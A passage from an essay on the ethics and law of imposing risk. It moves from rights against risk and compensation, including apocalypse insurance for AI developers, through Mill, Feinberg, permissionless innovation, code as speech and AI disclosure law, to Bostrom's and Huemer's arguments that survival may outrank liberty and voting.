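A right against risk might carry more weight if everyone who infringed it owed compensation. But having to pay that compensation could paralyse people as effectively as a prohibition. A motorist would have to find every pedestrian she passed, work out how much danger she had put each of them in and send each one a fraction of a cent. Nozick similarly objects that such a scheme would be enormously expensive to run. The philosopher Sune Holm found serious practical faults in both thresholds and compensation. He concluded that the paralysis problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless somebody can say which risks are high enough to count.

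Smith tries to say which risks violate the right by changing what "high" means. He adds a second account of risk to the usual one, on which a risk is higher the less explanation the harm would need if it happened. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the neighbour's death in the gunman's game would need no more explanation than any particular set of winning lottery numbers. Her death in a fire caused by making toast would need more, perhaps faulty wiring, something flammable near the toaster, and a reason why nobody raised the alarm. Smith calls a harm "normal" when it needs no special explanation, and he proposes that we have a right against acts whose more or less normal results include harm to us. The gunman's game violates this right however many revolvers he uses, but making toast does not.

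It also covers the river case. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, then it would be normal for at least one particular person to die, and if everyone downstream faces the same danger, it would be normal for any one of them to die. So the right still applies to the polluter when the danger is spread over a million people.

The plant is a harder case for Smith. A reactor accident normally has to be explained by a series of failures, such as a stuck valve, a failed backup and an operator who misread a gauge. Judged by normalcy alone, the plant therefore resembles a toaster, even though it is expected to cause ten deaths a year. Smith notes that people could also have a right against high probabilities of harm. Such a right would probably give a better verdict on the plant, but it brings back Nozick's problem of where to put the cut-off.

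### What the company would owe the town

Compensation is more practical for one large plant than for millions of motorists, because the company knows whom it endangers and roughly how much. At $10 million per statistical life, the payment is:

- for each resident, 1/10,000 × $10 million = $1,000 a year;
- for the whole town, 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million a year.

The plant gives each resident a benefit worth only $500. If this counts toward the payment, the company still owes $50 million a year. Nozick judges pollution in much the same way, by whether the people who benefit from it would pay enough to compensate the people it harms. If the company and its customers can't pay the residents what they are owed, the plant is not worth the danger it creates. McCarthy's test gives the same result, because the burden on a resident is twice her benefit. So does Hansson's, because the arrangement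 leaves her worse off.

If the company did pay the full $1,000 on top of the $500 benefit, the case for a ban would be considerably weaker, because the average resident would come out ahead. But a resident who wants $2,000 to accept the risk would still be $500 short. If the company has to meet every resident's own price, people have a reason to exaggerate, and one person who refuses at any price can block the plant. If the company may pay a standard rate instead, it can build over that person's objection. Someone has to set that rate, and no one seems to have a better claim to do so than the town's voters or their representatives. The right therefore limits what a majority may do to a dissenter, but the town still has to make a collective decision.

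The timing of the payment matters too. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft, after facing a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to offer him compensation for that risk once he has lost the arm, and argues that he should be compensated for the injury itself.

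He defends a form of contractualism, the theory that people may do only what nobody could reasonably object to. In his version, a harm counts in full once it is foreseeable that somebody will suffer it. This works well for scattered accidents but less well for the plant, which has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident in fifty years. If the plant were instead certain to kill ten residents every year, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the deaths would be foreseeable and the objection to the plant far stronger. A test that requires probable victims can therefore miss a small chance that everybody will die.

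Compensation afterwards also fails if the harm is death. Handfield and Pisciotta (2005), in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, describe a hospital visitor whom researchers accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she develops it, no award is likely to make up for her loss if she does. Nozick suggests a partial remedy. While she is alive, she could sell the right to the money that her estate would receive if she died, and so benefit from it herself. This works only if the buyer and a court that can enforce payment both outlast her.

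### Apocalypse insurance

Nobody could collect on such a contract after human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explores the consequences in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, posted under his username, So8res (2023). He starts with ordinary liability insurance, which covers people who might do more damage than they can pay for. Someone who takes large risks without it keeps the gains if things go well and leaves others with the losses if they don't, which Soares regards as a kind of theft.

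An insurer would sell an AI company a cheap policy against destroying the world, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore thinks the company should immediately pay everyone it endangers for risking their lives, and pay more the more dangerous its work is. He says that developers have no idea what they are doing. If he is right, a disaster might need little special explanation, so the right Smith describes would forbid their work more clearly than it forbids running a well-understood reactor.

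Compensating people for even a small chance of extinction would be very expensive. At the rate used for the town, a company that created a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people would owe each of them $100,000. The total would be $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. People in poorer countries might settle for less than this American rate. But the rate is based on small risks. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might not accept $5 million for a 1 in 2 chance, and some people would not accept any sum.

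The bill also depends on a probability that nobody can look up in accident records. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that when experts give exact figures, the possibility that they are wrong may be most of the risk for everyone else. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. An AI company that calculated its own premium would be asking the public to trust that it had checked properly.

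A company that expects its AI to create enormous wealth could also try to pay for the risk by promising humanity a slightly larger share of that wealth. The promise would cost nothing today and be worthless if the AI killed everyone. Soares would let companies borrow against their future success, but he acknowledges that the calculations are subtle and does not offer a complete scheme. Because he doubts that the world could run such a scheme, he instead supports a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states.

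*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could pay survivors and push developers towards stricter safety standards, but they can't compensate anyone for extinction.

### Rothbard's objection

Soares presents his proposal as one that even strict libertarians could accept, but Murray Rothbard, an economist and one of the most influential of them, would probably have rejected it. In Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he allows force only against someone who is invading, or directly threatening to invade, another person's body or property. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and the aggressor must have begun to carry it out in an overt act. In doubtful cases, the burden of proof is on the person who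 uses force. A company whose reactor has never had an accident has not attacked anyone, so on this view the town would be the aggressor if it shut the plant down.

Rothbard worries that governments can describe almost anything as a risk. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that alcohol made people more likely to commit crimes, so banning it was a form of self-defence. He says that, by the same reasoning, a government could force everyone to take vitamins on the grounds that people who lack them become irritable and that irritable people commit more crimes.

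But drinking leads to a crime only if somebody later decides to commit one, and the government can punish that person without stopping everybody else from drinking. A reactor accident can happen without anyone deciding to do wrong. Starting the reactor is an overt act, and it puts the residents in danger from that moment. A low probability of harm is not enough to make the danger acceptable either. When the man with 100,000 revolvers points one at his neighbour and pulls the trigger, the threat is immediate and direct, and Rothbard would surely let her defend herself.

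A follower of Rothbard could answer that the gunman threatens his neighbour while the company merely risks an accident. The two do treat people differently, but it is less clear why that difference should decide whether the residents may protect themselves. Requiring residents to wait until the danger is immediate also assumes that they will still have time to act or that somebody will survive to sue, and neither is true if the accident kills everyone at once.

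Rothbard's demand for proof is easier to accept than his definition of a threat. John Stuart Mill also wanted those who restrict liberty to justify doing so, but he counted a definite risk of damage to other people as a justification. The town can meet the demand for proof because everyone accepts the 1 in 10,000 figure, while a legislature that bans a technology on a vague suspicion cannot, even if the suspicion later turns out to be right.

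## The view that freedom comes first until harm is shown

Mill's demand for proof is part of a wider argument for leaving people alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), he holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. It may argue or plead with someone for his own good but may not force him. This rule, now known as the harm principle, applies to majorities as well as kings. Mill points out that the "people" who exercise power are not always the people subject to it, and that a majority may want to oppress the rest.

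Where Nozick starts from natural rights, Mill appeals only to utility, in the broad sense of people's permanent interests as beings who can improve. A follower of Mill therefore can't settle the dispute about the plant by asserting the company's right to build it. She has to show that people do better in the long run if companies are free until somebody shows harm.

### What Mill says about risk and poison

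In *On Liberty*, Mill allows society to restrict conduct before it harms anyone. He writes that where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public, the case falls under morality or law rather than liberty. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He also thinks the law may penalise someone with a conviction for drunken violence for getting drunk again, even if he hurts no one this time.

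Mill contrasts definite risk with "merely contingent" injury, which he thinks society can bear. By "contingent" injury he means the effect on society of conduct that hurts mainly the person who engages in it and costs society only his usefulness. He doesn't mean any injury that is unlikely, so this passage doesn't imply that he would let the company build because an accident will probably never happen. An accident at the plant would kill the people next door, and a known chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is a definite risk, though a small one. However, Mill never says how probable a harm must be before the risk counts as definite, or what to do if nobody knows the probability.

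Mill also trusts majorities more on duties to others than on private conduct. He thinks a majority is as likely to be wrong as right about how someone should run his own life. On duties to others, he thinks it is often wrong but more often right, because people have to judge only how the conduct would affect themselves. This assumes that people can tell how a practice will affect them, and with a new technology they may disagree about exactly that.

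Mill argues in *On Liberty* that even a real chance of damage does not always justify interference. In his view, someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but they have no claim to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. His argument would not support a town that banned a reactor to protect the owners of an old coal plant from competition.

Mill would also give the company less support than it might expect. He regards selling to the public as a social act within society's jurisdiction. He favours free trade for its results, because it gives buyers cheaper and better goods. He accepts that governments may in principle impose sanitary rules and protect workers in dangerous jobs. When a government makes a product impossible to obtain, he objects on behalf of the buyers.

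Mill uses poison as his example of a dangerous product with good uses. He argues that the government should ban it if people bought it only to commit murder. Because they also have innocent reasons to buy it, he looks for rules that hinder murderers and barely inconvenience anyone else. Sellers should have to label it, which does not violate liberty because no buyer could want to remain unaware that the product is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because it would always add expense for legitimate buyers and would sometimes prevent them from getting poison. Instead, the seller could record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gave. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness.

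The register deters poisoners by making them easy to catch, so it does not stop one who doesn't care about being caught, and it does not prevent accidents. Mill accepts these gaps because he thinks governments can abuse the power to prevent crime much more easily than the power to punish it. Officials, he argues, can truthfully describe almost any freedom as making some offence easier. Accepting the gaps is reasonable when a poisoner can kill one household, but much less reasonable if he could kill a city, because the register would only help identify him afterwards.

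### Feinberg's scale

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, tried to say how large a risk must be before the state may restrict it. He begins from a presumption of liberty, and *Harm Principles* explains that only certain kinds of reason can rebut it. Preventing harm to others is one such reason. It always counts in favour of coercion, but it may not be enough to justify it.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg gives legislators rules for weighing the risk of harm. The worse a possible harm would be, the less probable it needs to be before they may forbid the conduct that threatens it, and the more probable it is, the less serious it needs to be. Legislators should judge the size of the risk by its gravity and probability together, then weigh it against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. If the conduct is extremely valuable, people may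 reasonably run risks up to the point of clear and present danger.

Feinberg did not turn this into a formula, but the invented town shows how the weighing might go. The plant is worth 100,000 × $500 = $50 million a year to the residents. At $10 million per death, the risk cancels the benefit when the yearly probability *p* of an accident satisfies

*p* × 100,000 × $10 million = $50 million, so *p* = 1/20,000.

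The real probability is twice that, so the town may ban the plant. If engineers then reduced the probability to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to $10 million a year, and the presumption of liberty would protect the plant even if 60 per cent of the town still wanted to ban it.

Feinberg and the democrats disagree here. Waldron would let that 60 per cent refuse the safer plant simply because they did not want to live beside it, whereas Feinberg would require a reason strong enough to justify the refusal. But somebody has to judge how much the plant and the danger matter, and the residents disagree about that, so the difference between the two views is smaller than it looks.

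Feinberg's scale also permits restrictions before the first accident. A grave enough harm can outweigh much of a technology's value even if it is unlikely. Some current defenders of a presumption of liberty in technology policy are much less willing to restrict a technology on those grounds.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Thierer (2016) argues that governments should let people try new technologies and business models by default, and deal with problems if they develop. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that inventors must first prove their products harmless.

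Thierer's main argument is that people find out what works by trying things and sometimes failing. He borrows it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that if people may act only when they know how things will turn out, they can't act at all. Existing dangers then keep hurting people because nobody may try the inventions that would reduce them. Thierer also distrusts the politics of precaution. Companies that sell an old technology can exploit public fear of its replacement, while the customers who would benefit from the new one don't yet know who they are.

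He allows exceptions, and mentions uranium and bazookas. He says precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. He thinks officials should compare the costs and benefits of a restriction before imposing it, including any new dangers it would create.

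It is unclear how these criteria apply to the plant. An accident there would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but it is improbable and may be thousands of years away. Thierer doesn't explain how to combine the criteria. If a danger has to meet all five, the exception covers almost nothing that a legislature would still have time to prevent, because a highly probable and immediate catastrophe has nearly begun. If severity can make up for low probability, as Feinberg allows, the exception is much wider than the rest of the book suggests.

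Thierer returned to the exception in 2020 on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front. He wrote that informal standards would not be enough against true existential threats and that governments would still need binding law. He wanted to reserve the word "existential" for dangers to humanity's survival and complained that pundits apply it to nearly every new technology.

Thierer has been more sceptical about restricting AI on these grounds. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dismisses bans and pauses as largely futile because rival powers will not agree to them. It allows that treaties and sanctions could help against some malicious uses. He has also warned that policymakers might replace a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with a real one, authoritarian government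 control over computing and science. These are serious objections to particular remedies, but they do not show that the danger itself falls outside his exception.

Other opponents of a ban stress the benefits it would prevent. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Feinberg would count these benefits in AI's favour, but a legislator would still have to weigh them against the size of the danger.

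### Waiting for the first case

In *Don't ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully*, Ryan Muldoon (2019), a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argues that governments should see which harms arise from new technologies instead of banning them in advance. Courts would handle the early cases, and governments would write a new rule if a pattern emerged that a rule would handle better. Muldoon calls this the standard approach of the liberal tradition. Laws on negligence, assault and littering already cover many of the harms that new products cause.

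Muldoon's main example is the rental scooter, which several American cities wanted to ban. *Consumer Reports* had counted more than 1,500 injuries over 38.5 million trips, or roughly one reported injury for every 26,000 rides. Some of those riders would otherwise have gone by car, which is far more dangerous, so a city that counted only scooter injuries would have missed the car crashes that scooters prevented. Muldoon reasons similarly about self-driving cars, which could crash millions of times a year and still be an improvement on human drivers.

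He concedes that precaution makes sense for some environmental and public health dangers. If children drink water contaminated with lead, no court can undo the effects. He also thinks San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies may well have been sensible, because people can reasonably decide that they don't want the state to track them. So his view allows voters to restrict some technologies before harm is shown, at least when their own government would be using them.

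Muldoon's method depends on early harms being small enough to survive and clear enough to trace to their cause, as scooter injuries are. Lead poisoning meets neither condition, because the damage is permanent and many children may have drunk the water before anyone notices.

Waiting is even worse in the case of the plant, because fifty years of safe operation would barely help the town tell it apart from a plant ten times as dangerous. The plant has a 99.5 per cent chance of running that long without an accident, and the more dangerous one would still have a 95 per cent chance, so the first clear evidence would be an accident.

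A defender of experiment could answer that engineers also learn from near misses, component tests and small reactors built far from any town. That is a good reason to permit those trials. But if the company has to complete them before it may build beside 100,000 people, the town is in effect requiring a licence. Wildavsky's warning still applies to the licence, since people go on dying from coal smoke while the company runs its tests. The town therefore has a reason to keep the tests quick, but this doesn't justify letting the first full trial take place next door.

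### Code as speech

Liberals have usually given inquiry and speech more protection than other conduct. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Research is partly speech and partly conduct. A rule that laboratories must keep dangerous viruses from escaping restricts experiments without censoring their conclusions.

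Software is harder to classify, because the same text can explain a method to a programmer and make a computer carry it out. American courts faced this problem in the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method together with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules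 before those judges reached a decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course he taught. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code. But it added that judges must consider what the code can do when they decide how far the government may regulate it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios used a copyright statute to sue Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, for posting a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post it or knowingly link to it. The court held that the statute targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. Someone with the program can unlock a DVD just by running it, without having to work out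 how to break the encryption as a reader of an essay on the subject would.

Governments therefore have more room to restrict what code does than the ideas it expresses. A ban on training AI systems above a certain size would mainly regulate a process, while a ban on publishing papers about training would regulate speech. A finished AI model falls between these cases. *Bernstein* and *Junger* protect source code because programmers read it, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical settings in that way, so the two decisions offer less support for a right to publish a model than for a right to publish a program.

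Judges are still working out how to distinguish speech from function. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for children. According to Masnick (2026), a critic of the ruling, the court treated blocking other people's speech as protected by the First Amendment but recommending it as unprotected. If Masnick's account is right, the court treated a feed as function, even though the feed selects what people read.

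### When a safety rule makes a company speak

Disclosure laws raise a different free-speech problem because they make companies say things they would rather not. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. This requirement resembles the poison label Mill defended. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law.

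The outcome depends on which standard the judges apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny, the usual standard for laws that dictate what someone must say, requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
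- The most lenient standard covers purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge, refused to suspend the California law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from his decision. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare AI models, and he applied the intermediate standard. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight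 First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a more lenient standard.

xAI also challenged a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. That case turned on timing. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), which criticised the ruling, the judge held that xAI could not claim irreparable harm to its free-speech rights after waiting almost three months to sue. A ruling on those grounds doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

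Laws aimed at catastrophic risk could be more vulnerable in court than a law about training data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 also requires them to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it forced them to "opine" on those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. This is sound legal advice, but it is hard to follow when a technology has never caused a catastrophe, because a developer's assessment of the danger will be largely a judgment.

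An order to publish an opinion of a reactor's dangers can face a stricter constitutional test than an order to shut the reactor down, because it compels speech, even though it is the milder measure. Mill ranked such measures the other way round. Of the rules for poisons he discussed, he thought only the requirement of a warning label was plainly compatible with liberty.

### Montana's right to compute

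Montana now gives computing in general the kind of special protection that speech receives. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, describes it in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* as the first of its kind in the world. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures in 2025.

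The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the government restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is essentially strict scrutiny, which courts normally reserve for fundamental rights. "Computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping data centres from becoming a nuisance to their neighbours.

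An earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) accepted only compelling interests in "public health or safety", but the final version dropped that limit. The bill originally also required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The enacted version requires only that operators have a risk management policy, which they may write after deploying the system.

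The act is weaker than its language suggests. It does not override federal law, so it could not stop Congress from banning superintelligence. A later Montana legislature could normally repeal it or make exceptions to it, as with any ordinary statute. The act also protects only "lawful purposes", so opponents of a new criminal ban would have to explain why it still protected a purpose that the ban had made unlawful. It probably mainly affects cities, counties and state agencies, which cannot amend it.

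The federal Constitution has been a firmer limit on Montana's legislature. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled on First Amendment grounds that the state could not enforce its law on AI-generated campaign ads against a former legislator and a political committee, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. The act lists protection from deepfakes as a compelling interest, but listing an interest in a state statute does not make it outweigh the First Amendment.

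Montana's standard also reverses the approach in *Jacobson*, which let a legislature choose between competing medical theories. If experts disagree about whether a computing project is dangerous, a Montana county will struggle to show that restricting it is "demonstrably necessary", so doubt favours the owner. A court could accept experiments, engineering models and expert testimony as a demonstration. If the court insisted on an actual injury, a county could still order a noisy data centre to quieten down after neighbours complained, but it could not restrict a system capable of killing people until someone had already been harmed.

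## The view that survival outranks both liberty and voting

Suppose an accident at the town's plant would kill all eight billion people on Earth instead of only the residents, with the same yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. On one view, a danger like this could justify a restriction even if it infringed important liberties and most voters opposed it. The philosophers who have done most to develop the case for this view offer reasons to put survival first, but leave open whether other reasons outweigh them.

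### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

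He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. They could not have kept the secret for long, since any bright student might have rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

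Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of what they are doing.
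- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Most people could survive such a disaster. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks preventing a catastrophe of this size could justify drastic measures despite reasonable objections to them.

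Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and some of them want to.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. If the superpowers could easily have found each other's missile submarines during the Cold War, each would have had reason to attack before the other did. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create a similar danger, because the leading developer might have to launch an unsafe system or lose its lead.
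- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe. This could have happened if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm set it off. In the extreme example that gives this type its name, a physics experiment converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

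The physics example is very unlikely, but scientists do make mistakes about the dangers of their experiments. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Physicists had been right about an earlier danger. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, they calculated whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not.

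### What prevention would require

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

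Changing people's motives would do little about Type 1 dangers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. If the number is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that 8,000 people are enough is log₁₀(8,000)/4, or about 98 per cent. Halving the group to 4,000 lowers that chance only to about 90 per cent. By similar reasoning, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

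He therefore turns to policing. In a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and flags anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. Governments might have to build the system before they knew what they needed it for, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Policing citizens would not stop states from attacking each other, so Type 2a dangers would require a global authority that could, for instance, order countries to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors to check that they had.

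Preventive policing would target acts that nearly everyone condemns, so its purpose is compatible with majority rule, but voters might reject the methods. Bostrom writes that if a biological weapon would let one malicious person kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without adequate controls. He applies this to an otherwise well-governed state that refuses the controls because its constitution protects privacy, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. His hypothesis does not require the controls to come about by fully legitimate means, and it allows for the possibility that a dominant superpower imposes them on everyone else in an emergency.

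All this describes what a vulnerable world would need. Bostrom calls the hypothesis that we live in one "an open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that it provides a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He does not judge whether these measures would be desirable overall. He says little about their drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks them minor. He also admits that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

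Bostrom adds that the strength of the reason to build the system is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance therefore has about a tenth as much reason as someone who is certain of it. But a government could abuse the system just as easily in either case.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reluctantly reached a similar conclusion. In a 2020 blog post, *The Case for Tyranny*, he describes an argument against liberty that he considers important and hard to answer. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Huemer thinks humanity would then not last a day, because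 someone among eight billion people would decide to do it.

This holds even if very few people would try. If each of eight billion people independently had a one in a billion chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8,000,000,000), or about 99.97 per cent.

Huemer also argues that people should take small risks of extinction seriously. He estimates that 100 trillion people could live over the next million years, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Most of those people do not exist yet, and philosophers disagree about how much they should count. Even if only people alive today count, the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

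Huemer then considers four possible remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they might not foresee all of them. They could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. During the Cold War, he says, the Soviet Union gave up on a missile defence system after the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the United States would respond by building more missiles. The third option is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. Huemer leaves the fourth option blank and asks his readers to fill it in.

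Huemer therefore ends with a problem he cannot solve, and he does not recommend tyranny in the usual sense. He says there is no interesting argument for concentration camps, or for banning private property or criticism of the government. When a reader objected that states have themselves destroyed whole peoples, Huemer agreed but replied that this does not reduce the danger from "crazy individuals". Another reader suggested making sellers of dangerous technology liable for its misuse, so that they would investigate their customers. This could work for guns but, as with apocalypse insurance, nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

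Huemer's argument is a stronger case against privacy than against voting, since a majority could vote to be monitored. To show that survival also outranks voting, someone would have to argue that giving everyone an equal vote is itself dangerous, or at least that justice does not require it.

### Porter and Gibbons on equal votes

Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue for the weaker of these claims. They start from John Rawls's "original position", an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in the society that follows them. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons reply as follows:

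1. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Extinction would destroy everyone's ability to act justly and pursue a good life, and so would a worldwide tyranny from which humanity could never recover. The parties would therefore care greatly about preventing both.
2. Most voters know little about politics and reason badly about it, because one vote is too unlikely to matter to repay the effort. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with quick, visible benefits. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk.
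3. Nobody knows which system does. A system that protected the other basic liberties might do better without equal votes, perhaps by giving more power to well-informed citizens or by choosing lawmakers by lot.
4. The parties therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They should instead allow societies to try different systems and compare them, an approach Porter and Gibbons call "political experimentalism".

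Porter and Gibbons say the parties have a significant but not necessarily decisive reason to drop the requirement. They do not claim to know that democracy handles existential risk worse than other systems, and they do not try to answer Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect. They also rule out any system that denies the other basic liberties, which excludes every ordinary dictatorship.

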